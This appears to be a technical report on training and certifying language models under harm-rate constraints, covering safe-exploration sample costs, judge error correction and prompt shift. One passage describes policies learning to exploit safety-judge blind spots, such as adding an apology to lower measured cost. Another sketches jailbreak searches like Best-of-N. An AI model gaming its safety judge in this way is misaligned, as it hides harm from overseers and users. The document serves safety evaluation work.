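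At ε = 0.01, the nonconvex count with gradients is 10¹⁴ before constant factors, which can be enormous. With one constraint and the most favourable slopes, the guaranteed margin is w/24. The rollouts per step grow as the inverse fourth power of that fraction, 1/24, which multiplies them by about 330,000. With five constraints, the guaranteed margin falls to about three billionths of w.

Usmanova and colleagues estimate that safety multiplies the number of samples needed by about ε⁻³. They compare their count of ε⁻⁷ with the ε⁻⁴ gradient samples that nonconvex training needs without constraints. In the convex case without gradients, they compare P²ε⁻⁶ with P²ε⁻³ for a method that knows its constraints. Both comparisons include the samples used to learn an unknown constraint, which the company would need even if it allowed violations during training. Shi and Wang's fresh-batch method also samples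 its constraints, and it needs order ε⁻⁶ cost values. The ε⁻⁷ count is larger than that by a factor of only 1/ε, or 100 at ε = 0.01. All these comparisons are between upper bounds. Usmanova and colleagues know of no lower bound for safe training with unknown constraints, so a better method might need fewer samples.

They also compared LB-SGD with two methods based on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all past measurements and uses it to decide which settings are safe. On a convex test problem with four variables, LB-SGD needed fewer measurements and took 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 41 and 213 seconds for the others. It used only one or two measurements per step, with very little noise. The theorem would have required vastly more measurements per step for the problem's eight constraints, so the experiment doesn't show that the version covered by the theorem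 is practical.

Applying the guarantee to a language model would require a reliable upper bound on M. If the true M is larger than the bound used, the cost can rise faster than the step-size rule allows, and a single step may take the model over the limit. The method also assumes that moving in some direction changes every cost that is near its limit at a rate bounded away from zero, but a network's cost gradient can be almost zero, as the flat regions in the one-parameter example show.

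### A policy-gradient version

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) applies the same barrier to agents that act over many steps. The method computes gradients from log π, so it is not zeroth-order. The agent learns from episodes, without a simulator that could restart it from any state. Because the horizon is infinite, the method cuts each episode off after H steps and accounts for the missing part. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, stopping after 1,000 steps changes either discounted total by at most 0.0043.

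The general analysis of LB-SGD would give Ni and Kamgarpour an ε-KKT point after order ε⁻⁷ samples. By assuming more about the policy, they show that the last policy is close to the best one overall after only order ε⁻⁶ samples. All the policies along the way are safe with high probability. More samples don't reduce the remaining error, which depends on how well the chosen policy class can represent the best policy.

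Their main extra assumption is Fisher non-degeneracy, which requires that changing the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the action probabilities. Large networks usually violate it, because many different weight settings produce the same outputs. Even the one-parameter model nearly violates it in its flat regions.

Ni and Kamgarpour compare their result with those of earlier policy-gradient methods. In the table, "average" means the guarantee covers the training policies taken together.

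| Method | Policy class | Samples | Violation | Policy covered | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Softmax | ε⁻² | Order ε | Average | Yes |
| PD-NAC | Softmax | ε⁻⁶ | Order ε | Average | No |
| NPG-PD | General smooth | ε⁻⁶ | Order ε | Average | Yes |
| CRPO | Neural softmax | ε⁻⁶ | Order ε | Average | Yes |
| RPG-PD | Log-linear | ε⁻¹⁴ | None | Last | Yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | Fisher non-degenerate | ε⁻⁴ | None on average | Average | Yes |
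| LB-SGD | Fisher non-degenerate or softmax | ε⁻⁶ | None at any step, with high probability | Last | No |

From the last two rows, they conclude that safety during training requires ε⁻² times as many samples, or 400 times as many at ε = 0.05. But this increase can't be attributed to safety alone, because C-NPG-PDA also uses a simulator, and the first two rows suggest that doing without one can itself increase the number of samples needed. Both of those rows concern softmax policies and a violation of order ε, yet the method without a simulator needs ε⁻⁴ times as many samples.

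The gap has also widened to ε⁻⁴ since 2023, because Mondal and Aggarwal's bound for general policy classes is of order ε⁻². Their bound permits a violation of order ε.

### Safe at every step or safe at the end

A Lagrangian method can use small batches because later measurements make up for earlier errors. A method that keeps every model safe can't rely on later corrections, so it has to measure each model accurately before moving on.

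Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and the model at each step stays 0.1 percentage points below a 1% limit. With a total failure probability of 5%, confirming that margin takes about 61,000 rollouts for the final model alone and about 200 million for all 1,000 models. A company that only needs the final model to be safe could train with a Lagrangian method for 10,000 steps of 32 rollouts each and then test the final model once, using about 381,000 rollouts in total.

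On real systems, the extra measurements can also cause more harm than they prevent. At a harm rate of 0.9%, the 200 million rollouts would include about 1.8 million harmful ones. The Lagrangian run uses 320,000 rollouts for training, so even if its harm rate averaged 4%, four times the limit, it would produce about 12,800 harmful rollouts. Limiting each model's harm rate doesn't limit the total harm during training, which also depends on the number of rollouts.

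## Errors that more rollouts do not remove

With enough rollouts, the company can learn almost exactly how often its judge will flag the assistant's responses. The judge here is a cost model that marks each response harmful or harmless. The company still won't know how often the assistant will cause harm in use. Let c be the true cost of a response, ĉ the judge's verdict, D the distribution of test prompts and D′ the distribution of prompts after release. The gap between the harm in use and the measured average p̂ is

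E_D′[c] − p̂ = (E_D′[c] − E_D[c]) + (E_D[c] − E_D[ĉ]) + (E_D[ĉ] − p̂).

The brackets contain, in order, the change of prompts, the judge's error and the sampling error. More rollouts shrink only the sampling error.

### A judge that misses harmful responses

Suppose the judge flags 60% of harmful responses, its true-positive rate (TPR), and 0.1% of harmless ones, its false-positive rate (FPR). If the true harm rate is h, the share of responses it flags is

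p = TPR · h + FPR · (1 − h).

At a true rate of 1%, this gives 0.6% + 0.099%, or 0.70%. After a million rollouts, the 95% interval runs from 0.68% to 0.72%, so the company would be very confident of a figure almost a third too low. A model with a true harm rate of 1.5% would be measured at 1.0%, which is the limit. Training against this judge has the same problem, because a Lagrangian method settles where the measured harm rate meets the limit.

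The direction of the error depends on the true harm rate. Below about 0.25%, false alarms outnumber missed harms, so the judge overestimates the rate. If the limit is 0.1%, even a completely harmless model would have a measured harm rate at the limit.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the formula for h:

h = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (0.699% − 0.1%) / (60% − 0.1%) recovers the true 1%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

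The company has to estimate those rates from responses that people have labelled. With unlimited judge verdicts, m₁ labelled harmful responses and m₀ labelled harmless ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

[h² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − h)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)².

When harm is rare, the TPR is hard to estimate because a random sample contains few harmful responses. At a 1% harm rate, a thousand labeled responses include only about ten harmful ones.

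Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average verdict over all rollouts and subtracts the average difference between judge and human verdicts on the labelled ones, so it doesn't require estimating the judge's error rates. A refinement, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives variance formulas for all three methods and proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The table applies these formulas to the example, assuming that the rollouts to label are chosen at random and that judge verdicts are unlimited.

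| Method | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9,900 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9,400 |
| PPI | 5,000 |
| PPI++ | 4,800 |

The judge saves at most about half the labels, because the harmful responses it misses make up 0.4% of all responses and only people can find them. Labelling flagged and unflagged responses at different rates reduces the total to about 4,300, with all but about 160 going to unflagged responses. A judge that caught 95% of harmful responses would help more, because PPI++ would then need only about 1,400 labels.

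Some judges are too inaccurate to help. The analysis of Lee and colleagues implies that, at a 1% harm rate, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses must be right more than 99% of the time for their correction to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. *The RAT* (2026) describes a similar result for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its judge had a high false-positive rate, and even a large number of its verdicts could not replace a modest amount of human annotation.

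Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They convert the true limit d into a limit on the flag rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR) · d, then lower that limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimated error rates. They also derive when this test is more likely than human labels alone to pass a safe model. With a harm rate of 0.5%, a limit of 1% and an FPR of 0.1%, the test has this advantage only if the judge catches more than about 85% of harmful responses. The judge in the example catches 60%, so the company would do better to use the human labels alone.

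Feng and colleagues' safety guarantee also weakens when harm is rare. Their bound on the chance of passing an unsafe model is the chosen failure probability plus terms of order 1/√m₁, 1/√m₀ and one over the square root of the number of judge verdicts. With ten harmful responses among the labels, 1/√m₁ is 0.32, far above a failure probability of 0.05. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds. In their experiments, PPI usually passed more safe models than their own test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human and judge labels by constrained maximum likelihood.

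The company can also run a simple exact test by counting every flagged response as harmful and using people only to look for harm among the unflagged ones. For a model with a harm rate of 0.5%, the judge flags 0.4% of responses and misses harm in another 0.2%. Under a 1% limit, the company then has to show from the labels that missed harm is below 0.6% of responses. If the flag rate is known almost exactly, about 2,600 labels give this model a 95% chance of passing, compared with 3,137 without a judge.

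### How training changes the error rates

Lee and colleagues point out that the labelled responses don't need the same harm rate as the test responses. The company could therefore label a collection with many harmful responses, which would make the TPR much easier to estimate. With about 490 harmful and 3,160 harmless labelled responses, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would reach the standard error in the table. PPI would be biased on such a collection.

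This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the collection and on the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, counting a correct answer as positive, TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's error rates for both could reverse which model seemed better. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by TPR − FPR, so when that difference is small, any mismatch in error rates has a larger effect on the estimate.

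Error rates also vary with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit content such as violence. All seven judges in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) missed most unsafe responses written as acrostics. Judges may also fail to apply a company's own definition of harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that the judges rarely changed their verdicts when a new safety definition conflicted with their existing one.

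Fine-tuning against a judge predictably worsens the judge's error rates. Suppose 5% of the starting model's responses are harmful and the judge catches 60% of them. Training cuts the harmful responses that the judge detects from 3% to 0.3% of all responses and leaves the other 2% unchanged. The true harm rate is now 2.3%, but the judge catches only 13% of the harmful responses. If the company still corrects for missed harm using the old 60% catch rate, it will estimate a harm rate of 0.5%.

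Training can also increase the harm that the judge misses. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given multiplier λ is proportional to π₀ · e^((r − λĉ)/β). If two harmful responses to the same prompt have equal rewards and start out equally likely, but the judge flags only one, the unflagged response becomes e^(λ/β) times as likely as the flagged one. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that is about 150 times as likely. Training makes unflagged harmful responses more common if they earn more reward than safe ones.

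Optimisation can find such errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined attacks that search for prompts to make a model produce harmful responses. Some attacks use a judge to guide the search or to pick the most harmful of many responses. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. The paper found that many attacks owed much of their apparent success to false alarms. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The labels don't show how much harm judges miss, because people saw only flagged responses.

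These attacks search for responses that the judge flags, whereas safety training favours unflagged ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites two 2025 papers on errors that training could exploit. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Li and colleagues found that optimised attacks could make judges pass every harmful output as safe. A policy could learn to add the apology during training because it lowers the measured cost. Neither result shows how often this happens during fine-tuning.

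The company should therefore draw its labelled responses from the final model. Labels on responses from the starting model or an earlier checkpoint measure how the judge performs on different responses from those the final model produces.

### A cost with no fixed zero

Training a graded cost model on comparisons can introduce another error. Comparisons alone don't fix the cost's zero point, so the constraint "expected cost ≤ 0" has no meaning until labels set one. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt x, so adding any function f(x) to the cost leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. The unknown shift can therefore differ between prompts, and the comparisons don't establish whether a response to one prompt is worse than a response to another.

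Suppose a harmful response to some prompt scores 3 and a harmless one scores −1. Subtracting 5 from both gives −2 and −6. The predicted comparison between them is the same, but a model that always gives the harmful response now meets a cost limit of 0. Over all prompts, adding f(x) to the scores for each prompt x changes the expected cost by E[f(x)].

The shift doesn't matter when a developer trains with a fixed multiplier, because it acts like a baseline in the policy gradient and cancels out of the best policy under a KL penalty. It does affect the multiplier updates and the final test, because both compare the cost with a limit.

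Safe RLHF fixes the zero with its safety labels. Its cost model treats σ(c(x, y)) as the probability that an annotator marks the response harmful, and its training loss includes

−log σ(c) for harmful responses and −log σ(−c) for harmless ones.

In the example, subtracting 5 would lower the predicted probability that the harmful response is labelled harmful from 95% to 12%, so the labels rule out the shift. A cost of zero then means annotators would be evenly split on whether a response is harmful. For responses near zero cost, the shift estimated from k labels on one prompt has a standard error of about 2/√k, or 0.2 with 100 labels. A neural network shares information between prompts, so it needs far fewer labels per prompt, but its zero point may be wrong on prompts unlike the labelled ones. Chittepu and colleagues use no such labels, so the zero in HC-RLHF's guarantee has no fixed meaning.

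An unknown limit is manageable when agents observe noisy samples of it while they learn. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) give an algorithm for this setting whose total violation over T episodes grows only as about √T, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. Comparisons contain no samples of the zero point, so collecting more of them doesn't help locate it.

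### When users' prompts change

Even a perfect judge measures harm only on the test prompts. Let c̄(x) be the model's expected cost on prompt x. The change in expected cost after release is

E_D′[c] − E_D[c] = Σₓ (D′(x) − D(x)) c̄(x).

The total variation distance κ = ½ Σₓ |D′(x) − D(x)| is the share of probability that moves from some prompts to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from prompts with the lowest possible cost to prompts with the highest, so

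E_D′[c] ≤ E_D[c] + κ · (c_max − c_min).

With costs of 0 or 1, the harm rate can rise by at most κ. A shift of κ = 0.01 can therefore raise the harm rate to a 1% limit, even if the model was harmless on every test prompt. This would happen if a new app began sending 1% of all prompts and the model responded harmfully to every one. With graded costs between −20 and 20, the same shift could add 0.4 to the average cost.

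Most shifts do less damage, and the company can calculate the effect of those it expects. If questions about drug doses rise from 0.5% to 1.5% of prompts, replacing harmless ones, and 30% of the responses to them are harmful, the overall rate rises by 0.3 percentage points. The company can't do this for requests it has never seen. Replaying recent conversations, as OpenAI does, keeps the test prompts up to date but leaves out requests users will make only once a more capable model is available.

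The same problem arises when developers fine-tune a safe model for a new task but no longer have its original safety data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse training on the task with a penalty for forgetting a substitute, or proxy, set of safety examples. They measure safety by the average of −log π(y | x) on the original safe responses, minus the lowest value that any model could reach. They prove that this gap is at most of order

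1/λ + TV(proxy prompts, true prompts) + TV(proxy responses, true responses) + KL(true responses ‖ proxy responses),

where λ is the weight on the penalty, TV is total variation distance, and the last two terms are averages over the true safety prompts. A stronger penalty shrinks only the first term. The others depend on how close the proxy data are to the true data. The theorem assumes exact averages and an optimal solution, so these terms would remain with unlimited samples.

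The constants can be very large because the proof needs a bound on the size of log π(y | x). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, some 100-token response must have a log-probability of −1,037 or lower. At κ = 0.01, the prompt term in the proof could then be about 41, which would allow the typical probability of a safe response to fall by a factor of e^41. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the gap depends on than for certifying a model.

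A second theorem bounds the loss in task performance. The bound grows with λ and with the disagreement between safety and task responses, counting only prompts that appear in both datasets. Fine-tuning on code should therefore conflict less with safety data made up of general requests.

Chen, Shen and their co-authors tested these predictions on Llama-2-7B. They used Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, in place of true safety data. One proxy set had answers from GPT-4, and another had an older model's answers to the same prompts. The gap was smaller with the GPT-4 set at every positive λ, and smaller still with Orca itself. Task performance fell least when the model was fine-tuned on code. These results support the predicted role of similar data, but the experiments measured the loss on stored answers and didn't count harmful responses.

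### Users who search for failures

Rollout counts and total variation bounds both assume that prompts come from a distribution, even if that distribution changes. A user trying to make the assistant violate the constraint reads each refusal and rewrites the request, so the next prompt depends on the model's previous responses. Such prompts are not independent draws from any distribution the company could have fixed before the test.

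A user who keeps trying can get a harmful response even when the harm rate is low. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts will produce at least one success 95% of the time. A user who learns from failed attempts can do much better, because Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary rewording can turn a very rare safety failure into a common one. Once someone finds a wording that works, other people can copy it, so a prompt that had almost no chance of appearing in the test may become common in use.

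An assistant can also meet the average limit without resisting these users at all. Suppose attackers send 0.5% of all prompts and always succeed, while 0.3% of the responses to everyone else are harmful. The overall harm rate is then about 0.8%, which is below the 1% limit.

To test resistance to a specified attack, the company can fix the search procedure and the number of attempts, draw harmful requests at random, and treat each complete search as one rollout. By the zero-failure rule, 299 unsuccessful searches would show with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds on less than 1% of such requests. The Best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so this test could take about 3 million responses.

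The judge's false alarms also add up. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the judge would flag about ten of every 10,000 harmless responses, so nearly every failed search would look like a success. People would have to check about 3,000 flagged responses, and a successful attack could still look like a failure if the judge missed the harmful responses. The result applies only to that attack with that number of attempts, and a user could try another.
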